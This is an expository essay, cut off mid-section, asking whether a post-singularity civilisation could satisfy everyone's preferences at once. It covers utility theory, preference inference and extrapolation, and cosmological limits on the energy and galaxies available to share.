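# Can everyone's preferences be satisfied after a technological singularity?

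## The question and the argument from abundance

The question of whether a technological singularity could satisfy everyone's preferences lies on the border between philosophy, economics and the study of artificial intelligence (AI). The assumption is that machines far more capable than people have made matter, energy and labour vastly more plentiful than they are today. The question is whether a single world could then give everyone what they want.

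Four people live in a civilisation that can build almost anything the laws of physics allow. A woman wants a long and healthy life. Her neighbour wants the valley where he grew up to stay quiet, without roads or houses, even after his death. A pianist wants to be the most admired pianist alive. An altruist wants a universe full of happy beings. Medicine can give the woman her long life with a tiny share of the civilisation's matter and energy. Preserving the valley takes even less, since other people only have to stay out of it. The altruist wants far more, but satisfying the first two leaves almost the whole universe for him to fill. The pianist is harder to satisfy. Machines can give her better hands, better instruments and centuries of practice, but listeners may still prefer someone else's playing. With some luck, all four could get what they want in the same world.

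Conflicts arise when more people join them. If a second pianist has the same ambition, at least one of the two must fail. A developer may want to build a city in that same valley and have no use for a copy of the valley elsewhere. Someone may want the distant galaxies to stay empty, while the altruist wants to put his happy beings there. Extra energy would not resolve any of these conflicts.

### The terms

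The word "singularity" has several meanings. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher of mind Chalmers (2010) takes its core sense from an argument that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1965. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also design better machines than people could. Those machines would be better designers again, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Chalmers adds that the laws of physics rule out endless growth, but that speed and intelligence might still increase as far as physics permits. For a question about preferences, the effect on what people can have matters most. A technological singularity in this sense is a period in which machines much more capable than humans speed up technology until physical limits, rather than a lack of know-how, constrain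 what anyone can make.

This is a strong assumption. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, invites readers to imagine all the science and technology they would expect by 2125 arriving within ten years. Even that much progress could stop well short of the physical limits. In November 2026 leading researchers still placed an intelligence explosion in the future. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, expected one in 2027, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton and his co-authors had called it far from certain in a September paper, as Olson reported in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (2026). The date doesn't affect the question about preferences, which is conditional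 on a singularity happening.

A preference is one person's ranking of ways the world could be, including ways the person will never experience. The neighbour wants the valley to be quiet even after his death, so if bulldozers arrive the week after his funeral, his preference is not satisfied, although he will never know. Satisfying a preference therefore means making the world the way the person wants it, whether or not the person feels content as a result.

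A utility function assigns higher numbers to the outcomes, or gambles, that a person prefers. The neighbour's might assign 1 to the untouched valley, 0.6 to a valley with a single road and 0 to a valley full of houses.

A resource is scarce when there isn't enough of it for everything people want to use it for. Building land in the middle of a large city is scarce, unlike air on a hillside. A singularity would presumably end many kinds of scarcity, but it is unclear whether it could end all of them.

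Joint satisfaction, finally, is a single state of the world that meets every person's preferences, either fully or to some stated high degree, such as 99 per cent. The requirement of a single state is the most important part of this definition, because preferences that could each be met separately may be impossible to meet together. The first pianist could triumph in one possible world and her rival in another, but they can't both triumph in the world they share.

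### Dividing the universe

The simplest case for answering "yes" comes from Vladimir Nesov, who writes on decision theory and the alignment of AI with human values. He proposed a lower bound on how well a powerful and well-meaning technology could serve people who disagree. The technology would divide the universe into equal parts, one for each person, and shape each part entirely to its owner's preferences. The owners could then trade, because people also care about what happens in other people's parts. Nesov thought this would be a vast improvement on the present for everyone, even if people's values had little in common, and that any cleverer scheme would only have to beat it.

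Trade matters to the proposal because the valley may well lie in someone else's share. If its new owner cares nothing for quiet but a great deal about having more energy, the neighbour can trade some of his own energy for a promise never to build there. Both are then better off by their own standards. Philosophers call this a moral trade when the parties have different values. As long as nobody can make threats, nobody has a reason to accept a deal that leaves him worse off than the equal division would, so everyone does at least as well as under that division.

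Shares can be equal in value without being identical. Mathematicians who study fair division usually use the example of cutting a cake. Discover's *Dividing the Spoils* recounts that the mathematician Hugo Steinhaus began from a widely accepted standard, that when n people divide a cake, each must get at least 1/n of it. With two people, "I cut, you choose" meets this standard. The cutter makes two pieces that are each worth half to her. The chooser takes the piece he likes more, which is worth at least half to him and often more, since he may love the nuts that she ignored. When tastes differ, the shares can add up to more than one whole cake, if each share is measured by its owner's tastes. A universe has more variety than a cake, and someone who cares mainly about the Earth could easily swap with someone who cares mainly about distant stars.

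*Dividing a cake for the irrationally entitled* (2025) illustrates a more demanding standard with a cake for a million people. Each person must value their own serving at one-millionth of the cake or more, and must also consider it at least as good as anyone else's. Neither standard is the same as satisfaction. A woman whose share gives her everything she cares about might still rate someone else's slightly higher, and the altruist might envy nobody while getting one-millionth of what he wants.

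Nesov claimed only that everyone would do much better than now. One objection was that an altruist could lose from an equal division of the universe if selfish people were common enough, because most of it would go to owners whose use of it he might find dreadful. Nesov conceded that equal division could in principle harm some people, such as a person who wants above all to punish others. The intended victims would now live well, and the punisher's gain in power over his own matter might not make up for that. Nesov did not believe that any actual human is like this, but he offered no data for that opinion, and his claim that everyone would do better depends on it.

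### The argument in five premises

Getting from "much better off than today" to "satisfied" takes further assumptions. With those written out, the argument from abundance has five premises.

1. A utility function can represent each person's preferences and show what satisfying them would take.
2. An equal share of the available resources would be enormous, and it would in fact reach each person.
3. A finite share of that size brings each person close to full satisfaction.
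4. No one's satisfaction requires another person's frustration.
5. The number of claimants does not grow with the resources.

Therefore, after a singularity, one state of the world could nearly satisfy everybody at once.

Chalmers gives a good reason for laying out speculative arguments this way. Doing so shows exactly what an opponent has to deny, and one can then weigh the drawbacks of denying it.

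A little notation makes the steps visible. Let R stand for the total stock of resources and N for the number of people with a claim on it, so that an equal share is R/N. Put each person's utility on a scale from 0, for getting nothing, to 1, for complete satisfaction. (This presupposes that the function has a ceiling, which is part of what premise 3 takes for granted.) Let ε be a small shortfall, say 0.01. Joint satisfaction then means that there is some state of the world x for which

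Uᵢ(x) ≥ 1 − ε for every person i.

Premise 1 supplies the functions Uᵢ. Premise 2 makes R/N very large and gives each person a share of that size, and by premise 3 a share that large raises its owner's Uᵢ to at least 1 − ε. These premises yield N separate results, one for each person considered alone in their own part of the universe. Premise 4 adds that what pleases the owner of one part doesn't spoil things for the owner of another, so all N results can hold in the same world. Premise 5 keeps N from growing as R does, since otherwise R/N might never become large.

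Suppose that a share of size s gives a person a utility of s/(s + k), where k is the amount that would half satisfy that person. A share of 99k yields 0.99, and a share of 999k yields 0.999. The person is never completely satisfied, but enough resources can make the shortfall arbitrarily small. This doesn't require comparing one person's gains with another's, because each person's utility is measured only against their own maximum.

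### What goes wrong without each premise

If preferences do not fit a utility function, the machines have nothing to maximize. Someone might prefer the sea to the mountains, the mountains to the city, and the city to the sea. Whichever she gets, she would rather have one of the others. More capable machines would not help, because there may be no fact about what would satisfy her.

Premise 2 combines a claim about physics with a claim about power. The universe might hold ample resources for everyone while a handful of owners controlled all the machines that could reach them, so calculating an equal share for each person does not show that everyone would receive one.

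The third premise holds for some wants and fails for others. A person who wants to store a computer file gains nothing from having less space than the file needs, or from having extra. The altruist is at the opposite extreme. He has what economists would call a linear preference, so twice as many happy beings are always worth twice as much to him. If the universe were divided equally among eight billion claimants, he would get one eight-billionth of the value he would get from the whole, and that fraction would be the same if the universe were a thousand times larger. For people like him, resources stay scarce however much the total grows, and they can gain only by getting resources that might have gone to somebody else.

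Conflict between wants is a different kind of problem. The two pianists each want a rank that only one of them can hold. Manufacturing more goods wouldn't help them, just as giving every household a luxury car would move no household ahead of its neighbours. The developer and the neighbour are in conflict over one particular place. In both cases the obstacle is what the people want, so increasing R doesn't remove it.

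The number of claimants, N, could grow because a digital mind (one that runs on a computer) could be copied as easily as a file, and each copy might have wants of its own. If resources and the number of minds both double, R/N stays the same. In the discussion of Nesov's proposal, one participant raised a related difficulty: most people may in time become parts of larger people, making it unclear who should receive a share. The reply was to divide the resources once and for all among the people who exist now. This fixes N in advance, so new minds can't reduce the shares, but later minds would get only what the original owners choose to give them.

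Joint satisfaction could still be possible despite these failures. A false premise undermines only this argument for it, and the conclusion could still be true by luck, for example if only one person in the world cares about being the most admired pianist. A failure can also affect only some preferences. Two rival pianists do not stop the woman in the example from living to three hundred, and a world that satisfied all but a few preferences would still be very different from the present one.

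### Possible, actual, good

Discussions of this subject can easily confuse three questions. The first is whether any possible state of the world would jointly satisfy everyone's preferences. The second is whether such a state would come about, and the third is whether it would be good if it did.

A civilisation that can satisfy everyone's preferences may still not do so, because it can use the same means for other things. The quiet valley could be kept quiet, since nothing in physics or in the other three people's wishes prevents it, but whoever owns the machines may prefer to dig up the valley for its minerals. Chalmers makes the same distinction on a larger scale when he lists a cure for all known diseases and an end to poverty among the potential benefits of an intelligence explosion, and an end to the human race among the potential dangers.

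Four of the five premises concern only what is possible. Premise 2 also includes a prediction about what owners and governments would do, namely that the share would reach each person. A reader who finds that prediction naive can drop it, and the argument then supports the weaker conclusion that people could satisfy everyone's preferences together if they wanted to.

None of the five premises is about whether satisfying everyone's preferences would be good. They apply equally to every preference, including the wish for a long life and the wish to see an enemy suffer. If the punisher's chosen victim did not mind suffering, the world could fully satisfy them both, but many people would still think it worse than a world in which the punisher did not get their wish.

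## Turning preferences into utility functions

The first premise is that a utility function can represent each person's preferences and specify what it would take to satisfy them. Mathematicians have worked out the conditions under which a function can represent someone's preferences, but such a function doesn't determine what counts as satisfying them.

### From rankings to numbers

The least demanding utility functions are ordinal, which means that their numbers show only the order of someone's preferences. The neighbour ranks an untouched valley above a valley with one road, and ranks both above a valley full of houses. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent this ranking, and so do 100, 99 and 0. Such a list requires only that he can compare any two outcomes and that his preferences do not form a cycle. But ordinal numbers cannot support a claim that someone is 99 per cent satisfied. The valley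 with one road scores 67 per cent of the maximum on the first list and 99 per cent on the second, although both lists represent the same preferences.

The usual way to measure how far apart outcomes are is to look at choices between gambles. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out a theorem about such choices, which rests on four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two gambles, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
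- Transitivity: a person who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if a person prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to them as B for certain.
- Independence: if a person prefers A to B, they also prefer a gamble that gives A to one that gives B, when both gambles carry the same chance of the same third outcome instead.

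If a person meets all four conditions, then by the theorem there is a utility function for which they always prefer the gamble with the higher expected utility. Expected utility is the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

We can work out the neighbour's utilities from his choices. We assign a utility of 1 to the untouched valley and 0 to the valley full of houses. If he thinks one road for certain is as good as a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of the untouched valley and a 40 per cent chance of the houses, the road's utility must be 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

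The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If U is a correct utility function for him, so is aU + b for any positive a and any b. For example, multiplying his numbers by 50 and adding 10 turns them into 60, 40 and 10. This changes the expected utility of every gamble in the same way, so their ranking stays the same. Squaring the original numbers doesn't work. It gives 1, 0.36 and 0, which keeps the order of the outcomes but gives the gamble an expected utility of 0.6 and the road only 0.36, although he says they are equally good. The theorem fixes everything except the zero and the unit, much as with a temperature scale. Since each person's zero and unit are arbitrary, comparing two people's numbers requires further assumptions.

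### Three meanings of "satisfied"

The theorem does not define a level of utility at which a person counts as satisfied. Someone has to add one, and there are at least three candidates.

Under the strictest definition, a person is satisfied in outcome x if no possible outcome has a higher utility for them than x. This requires a best outcome to exist, and a person who lacks one trivial thing they want does not count as satisfied.

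A more lenient definition uses a threshold, so that a person is satisfied if U(x) ≥ t, where t is some level that counts as enough. Because the numbers are arbitrary, it is clearer to define t by an outcome, such as "at least as good as three hundred healthy years". But it is unclear who should choose the threshold. If it were low enough, everyone would count as satisfied by definition, even though people above it would still want more and might fight to get it.

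The last candidate is a fraction of the distance from worst to best:

(U(x) − U(worst)) / (U(best) − U(worst)) ≥ 1 − ε.

Changing the zero or the unit does not affect this fraction, because b drops out of the subtractions and a cancels in the division. The fraction does need a best and a worst outcome, or at least a limit at each end, and the choice of the worst can change the result greatly. Suppose a woman's utility is 1 for getting everything she wants, 0 for getting nothing, and −99 for centuries of torture. If torture is the bottom of the scale, getting nothing scores 99/100, so she would count as 99 per cent satisfied despite getting nothing. The argument from abundance avoids this absurdity by placing "getting nothing" at the bottom of the scale.

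These definitions no longer agree when a utility function is unbounded, meaning that its values do not stay between two fixed numbers. Suppose the altruist's utility is u = x, where x is the amount of resources devoted to happy beings. His utility has no maximum, since x + 1 is always better than x, and the fraction is undefined because there is no U(best). Setting an arbitrary maximum at some large amount B would give him a score of x/B, which shrinks towards zero as B grows. B could instead be everything that physics allows him to reach, but the score would then measure only his share of the reachable resources, and it would fall whenever astronomers discovered that he could reach more. Only the threshold definition works for him without an assumed maximum.

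A bounded utility function may also have no maximum. The function s/(s + k) from the argument from abundance, written here as u = x/(1 + x) with k = 1, approaches 1 but never reaches it. Someone with this function can never be satisfied in the strictest sense, but can pass the fraction test with a finite share.

### How to tell a bounded function from an unbounded one

The functions u = x and u = x/(1 + x) rank guaranteed amounts identically, because both rise as x rises. Watching people choose more over less therefore can't show which function they have, even though someone with the second is easy to satisfy and someone with the first is impossible to satisfy.

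A fair coin flip that either doubles a person's holding or leaves them with nothing can reveal the shape of their utility function. With u = x, the flip has an expected utility of ½ × 2x + ½ × 0 = x, the same as keeping the holding, so the altruist is indifferent at every level of wealth. With u = x/(1 + x), the flip has an expected utility of x/(1 + 2x), which is always less than x/(1 + x). For example, someone who holds one unit has a utility of 1/2, but flipping has an expected utility of 1/3.

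A person with the bounded function accepts the bet only if the chance of winning is above (1 + 2x)/(2 + 2x), the value that makes the two sides equal.

| Holding x | Utility x/(1 + x) | Winning chance needed if u = x/(1 + x) | Winning chance needed if u = x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 50.5% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 75% | 50% |
| 9 | 0.90 | 95% | 50% |
| 99 | 0.99 | 99.5% | 50% |

The two kinds of person behave almost alike when their holdings are small, so choices are more informative when people already have a great deal. Nobody has ever owned a galaxy, so researchers would have to rely on hypothetical questions. People could also refuse a gamble because they doubt they would receive the winnings or because they dislike suspense.

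At the extremes, both functions lead to strange behaviour. A person with the bounded function and 99 units would refuse any gamble with a 1 per cent chance of losing everything, however large the prize. The altruist would accept a double-or-nothing bet with a 51 per cent chance of winning every time it was offered. After twenty rounds, he would have about one chance in 700,000 of holding a million times what he began with, and would otherwise have nothing.

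Unbounded functions also cause a problem when gambles have infinitely many outcomes. If u = x, a gamble that yields 2 units with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on has infinite expected utility. The altruist would then give up any sure amount for the slightest chance of playing it, which violates continuity. We can avoid this by requiring utility to be bounded, or by applying the theorem only to gambles with finitely many outcomes, where unbounded functions are consistent. The second option is reasonable in a finite universe, so logic alone does not rule out the altruist's preferences.

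### Preferences that do not fit

Real people break the axioms. Completeness fails when someone cannot rank two lives. A man may be unable to say whether he would rather be a monk or a father. This differs from indifference, because an indifferent man would choose the monastery if it had a slightly better garden, and this man still cannot choose. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests representing such people with intervals or several numbers instead of a single utility. Being satisfied could then mean scoring highly on every number. Abundance might make this incompleteness harmless, since a man with a thousand years ahead of him could be a father first and a monk later, unless he thinks that a monk must give his whole life to it.

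The standard defence of the axioms is that others can exploit anyone who violates them. The woman whose preferences run in a circle between sea, mountains and city would pay a little for each swap and end up where she started, with less money. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that incomplete preferences need not lead to this, because a person with gaps in her preferences can avoid exploitation by choosing carefully. A counter-argument is that someone who could commit to a plan in advance would do better by filling in the gaps. Even if so, this shows only what an ideally rational person would do, and the machines would have to satisfy people as they are.

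Many people violate independence in an example that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. They first choose between a million dollars for certain and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of five million, an 89 per cent chance of one million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11 per cent chance of one million and a 10 per cent chance of five million. Many take the sure million in the first choice and the chance of five million in the second. If the utility of nothing is set at 0, the first choice implies that 0.11 × U(1 million) is greater than 0.10 × U(5 million), and the second implies the reverse, so no utility function can fit both choices.

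Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, cite Allais's work as evidence that people have incoherent preferences, and infer that no machine could build a world that catered to those preferences. This goes too far for the Allais choices, because the same people all prefer five million to one million, and a civilisation that could give everybody five million would not need to offer them the gamble. The example instead undermines the measuring method, because the neighbour's 0.6 came from a gamble, and a different gamble might have given a different number.

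Preferences also change. At twenty, a pianist may want to be the most admired player alive, but by two hundred she may want only to be left alone. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people partly construct their preferences while interacting with a system, so a snapshot may misrepresent their longer-term commitments. Giving the pianist a separate utility function for each moment of her life would represent these changes, but somebody would still have to decide whether the world should suit her preferences at twenty or at two hundred.

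### Why watching people is not enough

Suppose people do have definite preferences and the only problem is finding out what they are. Machines could observe everything a person does and infer the goals that best explain it, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a limit on this method that applies however clever the machines are.

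"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" models a person as a reward function R, which assigns values to what happens, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. If π is the person's complete pattern of behaviour, any pair for which p(R) = π is an explanation of it. Every reward function can be paired with a planner to explain any pattern of behaviour, because one can always define a planner that produces π no matter what the reward is.

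A pianist who practises for eight hours a day may want admiration and pursue it sensibly. She may instead want obscurity but always choose the worst way to get it. Or she may want nothing and practise mechanically, or value each keystroke for its own sake. All four explanations always predict the same behaviour, so observing her further cannot show which is correct.

Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this does not work here. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function together. The absurd explanations are among the shortest because they can be read almost directly from the pianist's behaviour, while a sensible account must include her biases as well as her wants. Reversing both the wants and the planning in the sensible account adds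 only a few instructions, so an explanation in which she wants the opposite of what she seems to want is about as simple. They acknowledge that the result depends on the programming language, since one could invent a language in which the sensible account is very short. They therefore state it for "reasonable" languages, a term that nobody has defined precisely.

Inferring people's utilities from their choices requires an assumption about how they err. Machine learning researchers commonly assume that people choose better options more often but not always, with the probability of choosing an option proportional to exp(βU), where U is the option's utility and β measures how reliable the person is. If β is 1, someone who picks the sea over the mountains 73 per cent of the time prefers the sea by one unit. If β were −1, the same choices would mean that they prefer the mountains by one unit and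 tend to choose wrongly. No observation of their choices could rule this out, so researchers have to assume that β is positive. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that the model also treats errors as random, while real errors are often systematic, such as giving more weight to losses than to equal gains.

Preferences may still be knowable. People often agree about what others want and when they are making mistakes, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that humans must share some of the necessary assumptions. A machine's builders would have to supply those assumptions, because even a more powerful machine could not deduce them from behaviour.

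### Armstrong's synthesis

In 2019 Stuart Armstrong published a research agenda for constructing a utility function out of one person's preferences. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes it as broadly a kind of inverse reinforcement learning. Armstrong looks for preferences in people's mental models, the way they picture situations to themselves, because behaviour is not enough to identify those preferences.

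The building blocks are partial preferences. Each one compares two situations along a single dimension and holds everything else constant, as in "I wish I were rich rather than poor". To find them, a machine would ask short hypothetical questions, or work out what the person would have answered. The questions have to be short because a long conversation could create new preferences. Each partial preference receives a weight according to how strongly the person holds it. The machine groups similar ones together, extends them to cover every possible world, puts them on a common scale and in most cases adds them up:

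U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ.

Contradictory preferences then lead to compromises. Suppose a man gives generosity a weight of 3 and wealth a weight of 2. Keeping all his money scores 1 for wealth and 0 for generosity, a total of 2. Giving it all away totals 3. If giving half scores 0.8 for generosity and 0.7 for wealth, the total is 3.8, so giving half has the highest utility of the three. Preferences about one's own preferences adjust the weights, so if he also wants to be a more generous person, the weight on generosity goes up.

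Armstrong prefers a utility function as the end product because he expects other kinds of preferences to be less stable once people or machines can modify themselves. He doesn't claim that the function already existed. *Full toy model for preference learning* applies the procedure to a simple agent with contradictory and underdefined preferences, and reports that working through the example suggested there might be a cleaner way to combine partial preferences.

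The main objection is that the result is not unique. Different reasonable ways of weighting, scaling and extending a person's wishes give different functions, and nothing in the person determines which one is right. The differences would be largest in unfamiliar situations, and a singularity would produce many of these. The altruist wants happy beings, but he may not know whether some strange arrangement of circuits contains one. Extending his wish to such cases requires philosophy, and Armstrong has agreed that standard machine learning cannot yet do this.

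Armstrong answers the wider objection by saying that the function only has to be adequate, and that many different syntheses would all avoid disaster because they would all include strong wishes such as not wanting everyone to die. That is a reasonable aim for safety, but satisfying everyone jointly requires more precision. Two functions can both rate universal death as terrible, while one scores a particular world as giving the altruist 99 per cent of what he wants and the other scores it at 40 per cent. Armstrong also notes that people tend to reject values imposed on them, so a person who is told what they "really prefer" may well reject the description.

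### Actual, informed and extrapolated preferences

The person may be right to answer "no", or may be mistaken. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, when it is actually in box B. Fred's actual preference, the one he has now, is for box A, but his informed preference, the one he would have if he knew the relevant facts, is for box B. Most people would say that Fred wants box B and that giving him box A does not help him.

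An extrapolated preference is what a person would want after changes that might include better reasoning and moral growth as well as more facts. Yudkowsky's Fred also wants to murder a man called Steve, and says that Steve is a danger to others. Inspecting Fred's mind shows that this is a rationalisation and that he simply hates Steve. But Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred does not want the murder in the extended sense, because the person he hopes to become would be horrified by it.

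Yudkowsky, an AI safety theorist, proposed that the first superintelligent machine should act on humankind's coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were and had grown up further together. The machine would act only where these extrapolated wishes agree strongly enough. Three quantities describe how an extrapolation can go wrong. Spread measures how unpredictable it is, muddle how much the person contradicts himself, and distance how hard the result would be to explain to the person today. Yudkowsky wanted the machine to be much more willing to prevent things because of distant wishes than to bring things about. For example, if there were an 80 per cent chance that people alive today, extrapolated very far, would adore cheesecake for reasons they can't grasp now, the machine should protect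 existing cheesecakes but not fill anyone's life with them.

The proposal does not aim to satisfy everyone's preferences at once. A strong wish of 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled wish of 60 per cent, and where people's wishes diverge, the machine would leave the decision open. Yudkowsky also meant the proposal as a starting point from which humanity could choose another arrangement. He did not think people literally have the utility functions in premise 1, writing that "human psychology doesn't run on utility functions."

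The choice among these standards can make joint satisfaction easier or harder. Removing errors and hatred would remove some conflicts. If Fred no longer wants to kill Steve, both can have what they want. But reflection could also make modest preferences more demanding. The woman who today asks only for a long life might, after a century of moral reflection, care as the altruist does about filling the universe with happy beings. Satisfying her actual preferences would take a tiny share of the available resources, but her extrapolated preferences would have no upper limit. The neighbour might decide that his attachment to the valley was sentimental, and a machine that satisfied this later judgment could build houses there even though the man as he is today would despair at it. Between human beings, Yudkowsky would let Fred's considered "I still disagree" settle the matter, because people are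 too bad at extrapolating one another's preferences and too fond of interfering.

Informed preferences are a compromise that stays close to the actual person. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* (2025) answers several objections to them, including that they presuppose an "inner rational agent", a perfectly consistent chooser hidden inside each fallible person, and that it isn't feasible to reconstruct what people would prefer if informed. It acknowledges that significant conceptual and practical challenges remain.

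### Whether preferences are the right target

Other researchers have recently rejected preferences as the target, mostly in connection with training today's AI systems. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences leave out too much to represent human values, because people construct them from reasons. The neighbour ranks the untouched valley above the valley with a road, but that ranking does not settle whether he would mind silent machines flying overhead. His reasons might settle it. He would mind the machines if he wants the valley to stay as his father knew it, but not if he only dislikes noise. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that everyone affected agree on standards for each AI system's role, such as the role of a good assistant, and that the system follow those standards.

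Li (2026) reports in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that philosophers increasingly doubt whether a machine that matches people's preferences also matches their values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces the assumption that it does to economics, and criticises current training methods for treating preferences as fixed and the same for everyone. This criticism of training methods matters less for premise 1, which gives each person their own utility function and could replace it every year.

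*Position* (2026) makes a more radical objection, arguing that even coherent preferences often make societies work badly. It also rejects negotiated standards as a remedy, because people with terrible values could negotiate terrible standards. It instead proposes a minimum set of properties that no system may violate, with wide freedom beyond that, and accepts that this would rule out a vast array of actual human preferences. On this view, satisfying everyone's preferences would be the wrong goal even if machines could do it.

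Pattison argues in *Philosophy & Technology* that preference-based methods fit approaches to justice that compare the available options, reduce obvious harms and keep revising, without first describing a perfectly just world. He considers what critics call a lack of principle a strength, because people who disagree about the ideal can still agree that one option is better than another. This is a good defence of methods that improve things step by step, but it supports premise 1 less well, because such comparisons can show that the neighbour is better off this year than last without showing how far he is from having everything he wants.

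## How much there would be to share, and who would hold it

The second premise of the argument from abundance is that an equal share of the available resources would be enormous and that every person would receive one. Energy is a convenient measure for testing the first claim, since machines need it for everything they build, move or compute.

### From sunlight to galaxies

Carl Shulman, who studies the transition to an economy run by AI, starts from the energy that people use now, about 10¹³ watts (joules per second). That is 1,250 watts for each of eight billion people. Sunlight delivers about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts to the top of the atmosphere, some 20,000 times what people use. If solar collectors captured 5 per cent of that sunlight, or 10¹⁶ watts, each person's share would be 1.25 million watts, which Shulman rounds to a million.

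A human brain runs on about 20 watts and a whole body on about 100. If machines became that efficient, a million watts could run 50,000 artificial brains or 10,000 human-sized robots. At 100 dollars an hour, around the clock, the 50,000 brains would do work worth about 44 billion dollars a year, which Shulman rounds up to more than 50 billion. That rate is based on today's wages, which so much extra labour would drive down, so the figure is best read as a measure of how much work each person could call on.

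*The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) estimates the total light of the Sun, of the Milky Way, and of all the galaxies still reachable from Earth. Dividing each total by eight billion gives the following shares.

| Source | Total power (watts) | Share per person (watts) | What the share amounts to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present human energy use | 10¹³ | 1,250 | About 12 human bodies |
| 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth | 10¹⁶ | 1.25 million | 12,500 human bodies |
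| The Sun | 4 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10¹⁶ | A quarter of all the sunlight reaching Earth |
| The Milky Way | 4 × 10³⁷ | 5 × 10²⁷ | About 12 Suns |
| The reachable universe | 4 × 10⁴⁶ | 5 × 10³⁶ | An eighth of the Milky Way |

Published estimates of the number of reachable galaxies differ by a factor of five. Ord's is about 20 billion. He counts every galaxy that light sent today could ever reach, which means every galaxy now within 16.5 billion light years. Multiplying the volume of that region by the estimated density of galaxies gives 17.5 billion, which he rounds up because the density is uncertain. Vladimir Nesov, whose proposal for dividing the universe opened the argument from abundance, uses about 4 billion in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*. He takes this figure from a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg on travel between galaxies, and describes it as the number of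 galaxies a civilisation could colonise.

Colonists have to travel more slowly than light, and the volume they can reach is proportional to the cube of their speed. Ships averaging 58 per cent of the speed of light could reach about 4 billion of Ord's 20 billion galaxies, so an assumption about speed could explain the whole gap, although different estimates of galaxy density may also contribute. Ord's figure is the better ceiling because it doesn't depend on a guess about spacecraft speed. It comes to two and a half galaxies per person, containing between 125 billion and 12 trillion stars. Most galaxies are much fainter than ours, so two and a half of them give off only an eighth of the Milky Way's light.

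### Limits that no technology removes

Nothing travels faster than light, and the space between groups of galaxies is expanding at an accelerating rate. Beyond a certain distance, the gap ahead of a spacecraft grows faster than the craft can close it. Ord calculates that about three galaxies pass out of reach every year. This is one part in five billion of the galaxies still within reach, so people could spend ten thousand years negotiating how to divide them and lose about one in 500,000. A delay of a billion years would put about a fifth out of reach. After 150 billion years, people could reach only the Milky Way and its neighbours, a group of 55 galaxies held together by gravity.

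How fast explorers travel matters far more than how soon they leave. At a tenth of the speed of light, they could reach only a thousandth of the volume reachable at light speed. That would give them 20 million galaxies, or one for every 400 people.

Distance also affects how useful a share is. A ship can return to Earth only if it turns back within half the maximum distance it could reach, a region with around 2 billion galaxies. Energy and matter from beyond that region can never be brought to Earth. Galaxies there are no use to the woman who wants a long life at home, but they would still suit the altruist, who doesn't mind where his happy beings live.

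The table counts only starlight, and a civilisation might collect more or less energy than that. Stars will radiate less than 0.1 per cent of their mass as light. Matter dropped into a black hole gives off about 5.7 per cent of its mass as light, so engineers who mastered this could get much more energy from the same stars. But 98 per cent of all matter is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to use, or gas spread so thinly between galaxies that collecting it may be impossible.

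Computation also requires a minimum amount of energy. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 joules, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. In empty space, which is now 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, it is about a hundredth of that. Space cools as it expands, and Ord estimates that in 500 billion years the same energy could power a trillion times as much computation as now. The cooling stops after about 1.4 trillion years, and hardware may fail long before space gets that cold.

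The supply of usable energy is finite and will eventually run out, although the smallest stars burn for trillions of years and new ones may form for up to 100 trillion. Ord puts the total energy of the reachable universe, in every form, at about 10⁷⁰ joules. If people could use only one trillionth of this, an equal share would be 1.25 × 10⁴⁸ joules. That would keep a 100-watt body going for about 4 × 10³⁸ years, provided neither the body nor the fuel decayed first. A very long life would therefore use very little of a person's share, but no known physics would let anyone live literally for ever.

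These distances and dates are based on the standard model of cosmology, in which a constant "dark energy" keeps the expansion accelerating. Ord warns that this is not settled. If the expansion does not keep accelerating, his limits might not hold, and much more could come within reach.

### Whether value has an upper limit

Sandberg and Manheim (2021) argue in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?* that limits on matter imply a limit on value. If the world economy grew by 2 per cent a year, it would be 10⁸⁶⁰ times its present size in 100,000 years. By then, people could at best have settled the Milky Way, which is about 100,000 light years across. Sandberg and Manheim generously assume that the galaxy's entire mass is turned into 4 × 10⁴⁰ people, leaving none for food or air, and that each person produces as much every year as the whole world does now. Even then, if humanity invested everything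 it could today, the annual return over that time would be only about 0.1 per cent.

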